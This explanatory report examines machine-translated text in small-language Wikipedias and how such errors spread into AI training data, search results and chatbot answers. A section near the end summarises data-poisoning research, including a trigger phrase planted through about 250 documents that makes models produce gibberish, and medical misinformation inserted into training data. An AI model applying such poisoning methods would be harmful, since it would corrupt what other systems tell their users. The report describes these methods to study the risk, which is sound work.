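Other users paste in text from Google Translate, which now supports 249 languages and varieties, or from a chatbot. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, advises its translators against Content Translation because it often breaks templates, the blocks of code behind items such as fact boxes. It tells them to paste the article's source code into Claude or ChatGPT, which can both translate the text and convert the formatting.

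Chatbots may also add or drop sentences when they translate, while ordinary translation programs mostly make mistakes within the sentences they are given. OKA therefore instructs the model in its standard prompt not to add text that wasn't in the original. It also warns users that Google's Gemini often summarises an article instead of translating all of it.

### Why Greenlandic is hard for a machine

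Translation programs learn mainly from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Developers can collect enormous numbers of these pairs for English and French from parliaments, courts and websites, but they may find very few for a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text.

Fulfulde is a low-resource language even though tens of millions of people in West and Central Africa speak it, because they have published little of it online. Judah (2025), in *How AI and Wikipedia Have Sent Vulnerable Languages into a Doom Spiral*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that Google Translate translated the Fulfulde word for January as June, and ChatGPT translated it as August or September.

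Greenlandic has only about 57,000 native speakers, and its grammar makes the shortage of text worse. Speakers build long words by adding endings to a root, and a single word can do the work of an English sentence:

| Greenlandic | English |
|---|---|
| illu | house |
| illorsuaq | big house |
| illorsuarmi | in the big house |
| illoqarpoq | he or she has a house |
| illoqarpunga | I have a house |
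| illoqanngilaq | he or she does not have a house |

The parts of a word also change when they are joined. The *u* of *illu* becomes *o* before *q* or *r*, and the *q* at the end of *illorsuaq* becomes *r* before *-mi*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a language has 2,000 roots and 50 endings that modify them, and that a word can have none, one or two of those endings. That gives 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 versions of each root. If each version can take 16 forms for case and number, the language has 2,000 × 2,551 × 16, or about 82 million possible words. A collection of a million words could include only about 1% of them, even if no word appeared twice. Many of the combinations would make no sense, but a program learning from that collection would still have to produce many words it had never seen.

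Translation programs usually handle unfamiliar words by splitting them into fragments that recur in the training text and learning which fragments tend to follow which. This works well with plenty of text, but a program trained on little may learn what Greenlandic looks like without learning which fragments can go together. It can then produce meaningless words, or real words with the wrong meaning. An English sentence with one wrong word is often still readable, but one wrong ending in Greenlandic can turn "has a house" into "does not have a house".

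Developers often train one translation model on many languages so that it can apply what it learns from one language to related ones. This helps Greenlandic less than it helps Galician, which is close to Spanish and Portuguese, because Greenlandic's nearest relatives, such as Inuktitut in Canada, also have little digital text. Newer models are probably better than the ones that produced most of the pages described below.

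### The closure of the Greenlandic edition

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, began running the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021. It had around 1,500 articles, which looked like a success for such a small language. According to Judah, Wehr found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them, and that a growing number seemed to come from machine translators. One article listed Canada's population as 41, and some contained strings of letters that were not words. Wehr deleted almost all of the articles.

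Google Translate did not support Greenlandic until 2024, so it can't have produced the pages deleted in that first purge. After it added the language, anyone could produce a Greenlandic article in seconds, and Wehr had to keep finding and deleting such text.

On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation's Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in the previous five years. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and the edition had only one active administrator to remove it. The committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project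 in Greenland.

Most of these reasons would have applied without AI. The edition had no community of Greenlandic writers before machine translation became easy, and it would probably have stayed tiny if nobody had used a translator on it. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the case as part of a wider pattern in which Danish and English dominate the higher education that many Greenlanders receive in Denmark, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish. But machine translation let outsiders fill the edition with text that only Greenlanders could judge.

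The committee worried mainly about the quality of the language, which is not the main worry editors have about AI text in English. An accurate article can still be written in bad Greenlandic, and both readers and AI systems trained on Wikipedia could learn wrong words from it. The verifiability rule doesn't help with this, because citations don't show whether the grammar is correct.

The committee sent the closed edition's remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop editions that are not ready to stand alone. An edition can leave the Incubator, though it may take a long time. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how the edition in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, left in January 2026 after 16 years. It had been dormant for many of those years until a group revived it by mobilising the community and training contributors.

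### How much of other editions is machine translation

Nobody has counted the machine-translated pages across Wikipedia's small editions. The best-known figures all come from Judah's investigation, and they are of three different kinds.

Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. One of them, Abdulkadir Abdulkadir, who corrects articles in Fulfulde, put the share there at about 60%. The volunteers know the languages and read the pages regularly, which gives them an advantage over automatic detectors, but their figures are impressions rather than counts. Because they spend their time repairing bad articles, they may also see more of them than a random sample would contain.

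The magazine did its own audit of the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences included machine-translated portions. The estimate excludes the shortest pages and counts pages that are only partly machine-translated, so it doesn't show how much of the edition's text is machine-translated. Still, readers would go to the longer pages for information.

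Noah Haʻalilio Solomon, who teaches Hawaiian at the University of Hawaiʻi, found about 35% of the words on some pages of the Hawaiian Wikipedia incomprehensible. This is the only one of the estimates that measures how bad the text is, but it applies only to those pages, not to the whole edition. Such pages are barely usable, since the remaining words often depend on the incomprehensible ones.

Together, the figures make it likely that machine text is common in several small editions. They don't show how common it is in small editions generally, because Judah presumably looked where speakers had complained.

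### The hope that a speaker will fix it

Most of the people who add these pages seem to mean well. Yuet Man Lee, a Canadian teacher, used Google Translate and ChatGPT to put a few English articles into Inuktitut, and labelled one of them a rough translation. Lee wasn't sure the grammar was right but thought a speaker might see the page and correct it.

That is the argument for seeding applied to translation, and it has some force. Correcting a draft can be quicker than starting from scratch, and a speaker who would never write an article about a volcano might fix a bad sentence in one. Large editions normally work this way too. OKA tells its translators that "perfect is the enemy of good", and that readers, other editors or bots will fix typos and minor errors over time, provided the information is accurate.

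Nobody edited Lee's Inuktitut article, but one Lee added to the Tatar Wikipedia was eventually corrected. Tatar has several million speakers, mainly in Russia. Lee told Judah that contributors from big editions assume somebody will fix their errors, and now thinks the Inuktitut translations may have been a mistake.

In editions with a few active editors, someone does fix the drafts, but the repairs take time those volunteers could spend writing about subjects that the English edition lacks. Abdulkadir had to repair a Fulfulde article on cowpeas, an important crop in the region, because it was largely illegible. Lucy Iwuala, who writes for the Igbo edition in Nigeria, opened its two newest articles for Judah and found that both came from Content Translation. They had English words left in them, and one used letters that Igbo does not have. Someone who knows no Igbo can produce a page like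 that in a minute, and an Igbo speaker then has to correct it.

A rough draft in a small language is a useful start only if it has few enough errors. A speaker can quickly correct a draft in which one word in twenty is wrong. But if a third of the words are incomprehensible, as on the Hawaiian pages, the speaker has to find the English original to learn what the sentence was meant to convey, and may as well translate it again.

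### Scots, where the translator was a person

The Scots Wikipedia had the same problem without AI. In August 2020, news outlets reported that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of its articles. The teenager had largely taken English sentences and swapped some words for Scots ones from an online dictionary, leaving the grammar English. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of the language.

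About 1.5 million people said in Scotland's 2011 census that they could speak Scots, so many could have noticed the errors in the Scots Wikipedia. Some readers did notice that its language was odd, and in 2014 Slate compared it to a transcription of somebody speaking English with a Scottish accent. But people who read Scots also read English, and have a far larger Wikipedia in that language, so few had a reason to correct the Scots one. The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to how fast an edition's errors will be corrected.

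After the publicity, Scots speakers and other Wikipedia editors reviewed the pages. They mostly deleted the teenager's articles rather than repairing them, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021. It has about 34,000 today.

One person spent years doing this to the Scots edition. With Google Translate or a chatbot, someone who knew a language no better could do it in a few weeks, and in dozens of languages at once.

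### Editions that check every page

Inari Saami has only a few hundred speakers, in the far north of Finland, and nearly died out in the twentieth century. Its Wikipedia has more than 6,400 articles, over four times as many as the Greenlandic edition had before the purge, and a fluent speaker has edited each of them. According to Judah, the volunteers say they care about quality rather than quantity. They want the edition to be a store of good written Inari Saami that younger people can use.

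So a tiny language can support a sound encyclopedia, though even 57,000 speakers don't guarantee one. Inari Saami probably did better because people already working to revive the language took up its Wikipedia as part of that effort. Outsiders would find that hard to reproduce. Building the edition also took years, and its 6,400 articles are still less than a thousandth of the English total.

A project in Wales aims to save time with AI while keeping fluent people in charge. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* sets out a plan for 1,000 new Welsh biographies of notable people in film, television and music, funded by the Welsh Government's programme for the language. The fact boxes and pictures come directly from Wikidata, which already holds much of its information in Welsh, so the names and dates don't need machine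 translation. People oversee all the content and are accountable for it. But Welsh has far more speakers and digital text than Inari Saami, so the method may not work for the languages that need it most.

### Paid translators and AI

OKA tests the same idea with more money and in bigger languages. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, wrote in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that 80 translators had published 10,000 articles in three years. About half went into the Spanish and Portuguese editions, which have large communities but still lack many basic articles. Translators choose an article, have a chatbot draft the translation, check it against the original and its sources, and publish it under their own names. Most are new to Wikipedia when they start.

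In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia restricted the project after finding mistakes in its articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes several of them. A draft on the noble French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, the volunteer who had earlier traced the beetle's footnote to a paper about crabs, looked up the page and found no discussion of the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text. Elsewhere, Lebleu found swapped sources and new sentences with no source.

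Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list to avoid hand-picking examples of errors. A few articles are too small a sample to give an error rate, but they suggest that the problem was not confined to one careless translator.

The editors did not ban OKA. Under their new rule, a translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked if anyone finds another case. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each claim, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

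The discussion also covered working conditions. An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for a full 40-hour week. It expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that some of the worst cases came from translators who worked unusually fast out of enthusiasm.

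The association's own figures suggest that the advertised pace was too quick. In late 2025 it studied 119 articles in 10 language pairs, which had taken 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. At 40 hours a week, the advertised pace works out to between two and eight hours per article. However, the advertisement dates from when OKA had published only about 1,500 articles, and the articles in the study may have been longer than usual.

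In the same study, translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publishing it. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish this output without reviewing it, and that translating an article can improve it.

These figures count the errors that translators caught, so they don't show how many got through, such as the one in the La Bourdonnaye footnote, which a translator could have caught by opening the book. The same problem affects Zimmermann's main defence, that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles. For the rest, Zimmermann describes only OKA's own checks, in which translators verify their citations and more experienced colleagues review some samples. Editors outside OKA may never have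 compared most of those articles with their sources.

Zimmermann accepts that the discussion exposed faults, including invented citations and translators who had clearly not read their own output. In the most serious case, a translator had added material that was not in the original, with an irrelevant citation. Zimmermann thinks translation is less dangerous than translators starting to act as editors and fill gaps.

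OKA's instructions had allowed them to do that. Under one version, which already recommended Claude and ChatGPT, translators could handle a poorly sourced article by translating all of it and finding additional sources for the parts that lacked them. According to *Ten thousand translated articles*, translators must now leave out any sentence whose claims they have not checked by hand against a source cited beside it, and they may not expand on the original.

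This rule should prevent many of the errors that Lebleu found, if translators follow it. It also makes each article slower to produce, because a translator working from French has to get hold of the French books.

OKA is also having a second language model compare the draft with the original and list possible discrepancies. Zimmermann says this supplements the human check and doesn't replace it, and is considering review by other translators as well. The comparison could catch an added or missing paragraph, but not a bad footnote already in the French article, because both versions would have it. The second model also has to know both languages well, which is reasonable to expect for French and English. For Greenlandic, it would have learned from the same few texts as the model it was checking.

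## How errors pass into AI training data

Errors in a Wikipedia article can reach people who never open it, because AI developers train language models on Wikipedia. If an editor later corrects the article, models already trained on it do not change. The harm an error does depends partly on how much other text about the subject is in the training data, and for a neglected subject there is usually very little.

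### From an article to a model

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes complete copies of every language edition of Wikipedia for anyone to download, and Wikipedia's licence allows other websites to reprint its articles. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies billions of web pages, including Wikipedia's, and gives the collection away. The same article can therefore enter a developer's training text by several routes.

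In *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, Johnson and Lescak describe some of the ways Wikipedia text enters AI training data. Wikipedia makes up a substantial part of both Common Crawl and The Pile, a public collection of training text. It supplied more than half the text for the original BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of one of its collections for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because other collections already contained Wikipedia articles.

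Developers then filter the collected pages with programs that guess each page's language, remove duplicates and discard pages that look like junk. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* that developers trained a widely used language detector on Wikipedia, and that some quality filters keep the web pages that most resemble a trusted reference text, typically Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia in some language is mostly bad machine translation, such a filter might rank more bad translation above the prose that native speakers write on their own sites.

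Johnson and Lescak found that almost all training sets built from Wikipedia include every article, regardless of quality. People who build tests from Wikipedia are more selective, and often use only its best or most prominent articles.

Corrections may also come too late. Meta, for example, trained its LLaMA model on Wikipedia text from June to August 2022, so a correction made that September could not have affected it. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) warns researchers about data and tools based on the Scots Wikipedia from before its clean-up began in autumn 2020. Google had released a multilingual version of BERT two years earlier. According to *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), the model's training text included between 44 and 88 megabytes of Scots, all from Wikipedia, so it probably contained many of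 the articles by the teenager who did not speak the language.

### How much of the text is wrong

Suppose that *n* texts in a training collection state a fact correctly and *k* texts repeat the same error about it. The error's share of all the mentions is

k/(n + k)

The government survey of the imaginary river Velna and two web pages that quote it might give the correct length, 23 kilometres, while Wikipedia's article and four copies of it give 32. Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 5, so 62.5% of the texts that mention the length are wrong. If 3,000 texts gave the correct length of a famous river, five wrong ones would make up only about 0.2% of the total. The table shows the error's share for other numbers of texts.

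| Correct mentions | 1 copy of the error | 5 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% | 87% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 14.3% | 40% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Five copies of an error make up the same share of the text about the Velna as 5,000 copies would of the text about the famous river. If no other text mentions a subject, as with an Ottoman bridge that a chatbot invented, a single copy makes up all the text about it.

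An accurate article about an obscure subject has as much influence as an inaccurate one, which is a reason to fill gaps carefully. If somebody published a correct article on the Velna and other sites copied it four times, there would be eight correct mentions and five wrong ones, and the share of mentions that are wrong would fall from 62.5% to about 38%.

Removing duplicates lowers *k* by deleting exact copies. But a chatbot's paraphrase or a translation of the Velna article would probably survive, because the wording is different. Removing duplicates also lowers *n* if the pages that quote the survey copy it closely.

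The formula shows how exposed a subject is, but not how often a model will repeat the error. A model doesn't necessarily learn the more common figure, because the text around a statement also affects what it learns. A handful of mentions may be too few for it to learn either figure, so a model asked about the Velna might guess.

### Languages that depend on Wikipedia

Wikipedia made up only 4.5% of LLaMA's training text, but it can be most of the training data available to a developer in a language with little text online. Judah's investigation for MIT Technology Review cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for AI models translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona.

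Google trained multilingual BERT on Wikipedia alone. The training data included 15.5 gigabytes of English, roughly 1,500 times as much as the 10 or so megabytes of Yoruba. Malagasy had between 11 and 22 megabytes. Shona, whose edition had about 5,500 articles in 2020, is not among the 99 languages listed. But Cebuano was in the same size band as Italian, Japanese and Chinese, because Johansson's bot had written so many articles in it.

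Judah also reports that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source of text for 27 languages. The figure comes from *Crawling Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) by Körner, Helfer and colleagues, who run a website where anyone can submit the addresses of pages in a little-documented language. Their software then collects text from those sites. Between 2016 and 2022 people made 202 submissions covering 134 languages. Wikipedia was the only source of text for 27 of those languages, but this shows only that nobody had submitted another site that worked.

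Wikipedia often supplied a much smaller share of the sentences in languages for which people submitted more web addresses. It supplied 12.7% in Tswana, a language of southern Africa, where three websites from Botswana each supplied more. Its share was 8% in Xhosa and 2.9% in Bengali. Körner and colleagues note that useful pages are often on sites that ordinary crawlers miss and speakers have to point out. Training data in some languages therefore depends on Wikipedia partly because developers don't know where else to look.

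*Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that for many languages with little digital text, automatic tools assign the wrong language to a page around 95% of the time. Clean text in these languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. Researchers who checked 205 single-language collections from five large public datasets by hand found at least 15 with no usable text. One of the five datasets, WikiMatrix, consists of pairs of sentences from different Wikipedias, matched by a program as having the same meaning. Johnson and Lescak warn that mismatched pairs can teach a model false "facts".

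### Models trained on the Arabic Wikipedias

The most direct test of how such text affects a model is *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2023), which trained a separate small model on each of the Standard, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic Wikipedias. Each model then had to fill in the missing word in 160 sentences about Arab countries, such as "The currency of Egypt is the ...". A model was correct if the right word was among its ten most likely predictions.

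| Edition | Articles | Words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1.2 million | 259 million | 43.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.6 million | 66 million | 8.1% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 0% |

The Egyptian edition had the most articles, but its model did far worse than the Standard Arabic one. Most of its articles are template translations from English. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, found that two registered users had created more than 95% of the articles, and that nearly half of all articles had fewer than 50 words.

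This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the templates. The Egyptian edition has a quarter as many words as the Standard Arabic one, and a model trained on less text would do worse even if native speakers had written all of it. The questions also appear to be in Standard Arabic, which would favour the model trained on it.

A better-controlled test used the Standard Arabic edition alone. Alshahrani and colleagues removed the 480,000 articles that bots had written, which were 40% of the articles but only about 3% of the words, and trained the model again. Its score rose from 43.1% to 45.6%, or from 69 correct answers to 73. This difference is too small to show that the bots' articles did harm, but it suggests that they contributed almost nothing. Removing the articles also made little difference in the researchers' tests of word associations.

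Developers can't fix the Egyptian edition in the same way, because the two users had ordinary accounts. In 2023, Wikipedia's records listed only 15 of the edition's 1.6 million articles as bot-written, so a filter that relied on those records would keep nearly all the template translations. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses other signs, such as how many people have edited an article.

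Developers still use the Egyptian edition. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, reports that the models' developers used the edition to prepare examples of long-document translation between Egyptian Arabic, Standard Arabic and English. Since they wanted long documents, they probably skipped most of the shortest articles.

### What filtering can remove

Tatariya and colleagues applied filters like those developers use on messy web pages to every non-English Wikipedia. They removed characters from the wrong writing system, exact duplicates, and near-duplicate articles. This cut about 30% of the articles and 12% of the text. The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its articles. Removing exact duplicates alone cut almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's articles, and many of the deleted pages contained only the word for "reference".

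Tatariya and colleagues put 113 small editions in languages with very little digital text into their best quality group, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. A shortage of text therefore doesn't always mean that the text is bad.

To test whether the deleted text had been useful, they trained small models in 50 languages on the full editions and on the filtered ones, then measured how well the models identified the topic of a text. Most scores hardly changed. The Cebuano score improved by 12%, but the score for Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Acehnese edition had only about 13,000 articles, and filtering removed 42% of its text. Even repetitive articles may be worth keeping when there is little other text.

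The result for Acehnese reversed when Tatariya and colleagues started from a larger model already trained on many other languages. Training it further on the filtered text gave a score 0.08 higher than training it on the full edition. A model that has already learned a good deal about language may gain more from a small amount of clean text than from a larger amount of mixed text. Most developers today would be closer to this second case, though the study tested only models that analyse text, not models that write it.

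These filters also can't detect whether a statement is true. They work because bots produce repetitive text, as in the Dagbani edition from Ghana, where 48 pages about different places had identical text. A chatbot's article on the Velna would be in the right script and have its own wording, so it would pass. The studies of the Arabic and other small editions mainly concern repetitive or badly translated text, so they provide little evidence about fluent articles with false details.

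### How few false documents matter

Research on deliberate tampering suggests that a small number of false texts can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting model produced harmful medical statements more often but did as well as an untouched one on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

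Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that training on much more correct text did not make larger models safer from the tampering they studied. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. This number worked for models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

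The error-share formula suggests why. The chosen phrase hardly ever appeared in the ordinary text, so adding more of that text did not dilute the false documents. Something similar can happen with an obscure river. Ten times as many web pages may contain ten times as many mentions of the Danube, but no more of the Velna if nobody has written anything else about it.

These results don't show that five copies of a wrong figure would have the same effect. In both studies, the researchers designed the documents to change the model, and 250 documents is far more than most obscure subjects would have. Ordinary mistakes are also less consistent. Several chatbots guessing the Velna's length might say 19, 28 and 35 kilometres, so no single wrong figure would dominate. But copies of one Wikipedia article all repeat the same mistake, which makes them more like planted documents than separate errors.

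### Training on the output of earlier models

As AI text spreads online, later models will learn from what earlier ones wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained a model on text by people, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and so on. The output got steadily worse, an effect they call model collapse. By the ninth round, a passage that had begun with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

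When AI models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare subjects tend to disappear first. Suppose a collection of 1,000 sentences mentions the Velna only once. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, choosing each subject at random in proportion to how often it appeared. There is a 37% chance that none of the new sentences mention the Velna, in which case the next model can't learn about it. After five rounds, the chance that the Velna has vanished is about 73%, compared with about 0.2% for a subject that started with 20 sentences. These losses come from chance alone, and real models also introduce errors.

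Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away the old text every time. They repeated the process but added each round's output to everything that came before, including the original human text, and the models did not collapse. They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If new text replaces the old, the error from limited data grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times its original size after ten. If the new text is added to the old, the error after *m* rounds is the original multiplied by

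1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/m²

This comes to about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds about 1.64, however long the process continues.

The reply is persuasive for language models as a whole, because people's writing from before ChatGPT is still available and developers have good reason to keep using it. But errors about a single subject can still accumulate. If the three correct and five wrong texts on the Velna stay in the collection and each round adds five more wrong ones, there will be 55 wrong texts after ten rounds, and their share will have risen from 62.5% to about 95%. The model would be no worse in general, but it would be more likely to give the wrong length for this river.

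Small languages may also have little human-written text for developers to keep. A developer who collects Greenlandic after people have filled websites with machine translation may find no large collection of older text to use instead. Adding synthetic text to real text could then have nearly the same result as replacing it.

### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders can count correct and incorrect mentions of a fact only if they can see the training text, which the leading AI companies do not publish. Even a list of sources would not be enough without details of how the developer filtered and repeated them, since it might have dropped most of a poor Wikipedia edition or included Wikipedia several times because it trusted the articles.

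Researchers can sometimes make an educated guess about whether a model was trained on a particular source. When Tatariya and colleagues trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on more Wikipedia text, it predicted that text unusually well almost immediately, which they took as a sign that it had already been trained on Wikipedia. This kind of test can suggest that a large source was in a model's training data, but it doesn't show which version of an article was included or what the model learned from it.

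If a chatbot without web access gave the Velna's length as 32 kilometres, the Wikipedia article would be an obvious possible source. But the chatbot's developer might have trained it on the original database, or the chatbot might have arrived at the same figure by chance when guessing a plausible length for a mountain river. An outsider could not find out which had happened by asking the chatbot, because its account of where it learned something would also be generated text.

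## How errors spread through search engines, chatbots and citations

A model that has learned the wrong length for the Velna keeps that error until its developer retrains it. Search engines and chatbots that read the web can repeat an error in a Wikipedia article within a day and pick up the correction about as fast. Journalists and other websites also copy the error, and Wikipedia's editors sometimes cite those copies as evidence for it.

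### From a page to an answer

A search engine copies web pages into an index. When somebody types a query, it finds the matching pages and ranks them, partly by how many other sites link to them. Wikipedia usually ranks high because so many sites link to it.

Google now places an AI Overview above some search results. This is a short summary that a language model writes from pages the system has retrieved, with links to them. A chatbot that can search works in a similar way. The model writes a search query, the system fetches some of the pages it finds, and the model uses their text to write its answer. It could therefore give the length of the Velna without having learned anything about the river in training.

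Few people open the pages linked in an AI summary. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search analytics, cites research in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that showed one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite another study that found AI Overviews cut visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

Fewer visitors probably means fewer corrections. If the monthly repair rate in the error-stock model also fell by 15%, from 1% to 0.85%, the stock of errors would settle at about 58,800 instead of 50,000.

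### Data voids

In *Data Voids* (2018), Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and danah boyd, founder of the research institute Data & Society, call a search term a data void when little relevant material on it exists, or only bad material. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone searched for until November 2017, when a gunman killed more than two dozen people in a church there. Searches then surged, and people who wanted to blame left-wing activists could reach a large audience because so little else had been written about the town.

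A wrong page about the Danube competes with thousands of others, so it will probably rank far down the results, and a chatbot that reads several pages will find that the others contradict it. A poor page about the Velna can rank first because no better one exists online. The government survey doesn't help if it is a printed book that no search engine has indexed.

Usually nobody is trying to exploit a void like the Velna. The danger is that a careless page will be the only one.

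### How quickly a new page changes an answer

According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how errors spread by writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The page described a made-up contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

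This was a single page on a subject with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often a false page would prevail over accurate ones. But many neglected subjects also have almost no competing pages. Sage Ross told the Wiki Education panel that people promoting a person, product or cause now target even obscure Wikipedia articles for this reason.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long a change to an existing page takes to appear in AI services' answers. Between September and November 2026, they put pages containing unguessable codes on two websites they controlled and asked AI services for the codes, which a service could give only if it had read the page. They then changed the pages and asked again.

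The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep a copy of each page they fetch and use it to answer later questions, including other customers'. After a page changed, OpenAI's service began to give the new version in about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep giving the old one for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date.

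The researchers also asked each service about public pages that display a constantly rising number, so each answer showed how old the service's copy of the page was. Google's copies were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

These delays hardly matter for an error that has already spent years in a rarely edited article. However, Chen and colleagues gave the services each page's address, and a chatbot that had to search for the page might take longer. Correcting Wikipedia also does not change the copies on other websites.

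### How often AI answers cite Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia is among the sites that AI answers cite most. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia received about 3.6% of all citations, more than any other site. *User First Intelligence* reports that it was also the most cited site in an audit of five systems on 11,000 real queries.

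Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. The English Wikipedia supplied 4.4% of the pages the Overviews cited, second only to YouTube. That is about 2,700 citations, so at most about one Overview in three cited it. Wikipedia's share may be higher for obscure subjects, where it has fewer competitors, but none of these audits looked at those subjects separately.

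AI answers cite Grokipedia much less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson report that the marketing firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in March 2026 and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. Wikipedia also has five times as many pages, according to Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, so it gets about 14 times as many citations per page.

Most citations of Grokipedia came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search. Ahrefs found that it did badly in AI Overviews, probably because those depend heavily on ordinary search results, where it ranks lower than Wikipedia. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes an analyst who saw ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all begin to recommend it less often in late January or early February 2026, as it slipped in Google's rankings. This suggests search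 ranking influences what chatbots cite, though the chatbots could have changed separately at the same time.

Citation counts go out of date quickly. Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within a few weeks in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The firm that measured the fall could not rule out a fault in its data.

Grokipedia can affect what people read about obscure subjects even if they never visit it. DiResta and Robertson found that millions of its minor pages have had no visits, but a chatbot can still retrieve them. Some of these pages also repeat Wikipedia without citing it. Grok adapted more than half of Grokipedia's articles from Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations of Wikipedia and its sister sites in the whole encyclopedia, about one in every 100,000 citations. If a chatbot found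 the same figure in both encyclopedias, such as 32 kilometres, it might present them as two sources that agree.

### How often AI summaries misreport their sources

The largest recent measurement of errors in AI summaries also comes from Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages the Overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

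| What the cited pages showed | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| They stated the claim | 84.6% |
| They implied the claim | 4.4% |
| They did not mention it | 7.0% |
| At least one contradicted it | 2.7% |
| They disagreed with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows total 11.0% of claims, or about 1.4 in a typical Overview of 13 claims. Some of the 7.0% may have had support that the software failed to retrieve. About 42% of the Overviews had no unsupported claims.

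The test measures how well an Overview matches its sources, which may be wrong. If an Overview said that the Velna was 32 kilometres long and cited Wikipedia, the claim would count as supported. The share of false claims could therefore be higher or lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues also found that Overviews with more credible sources did not match them noticeably better, so better sources alone would not remove these mistakes.

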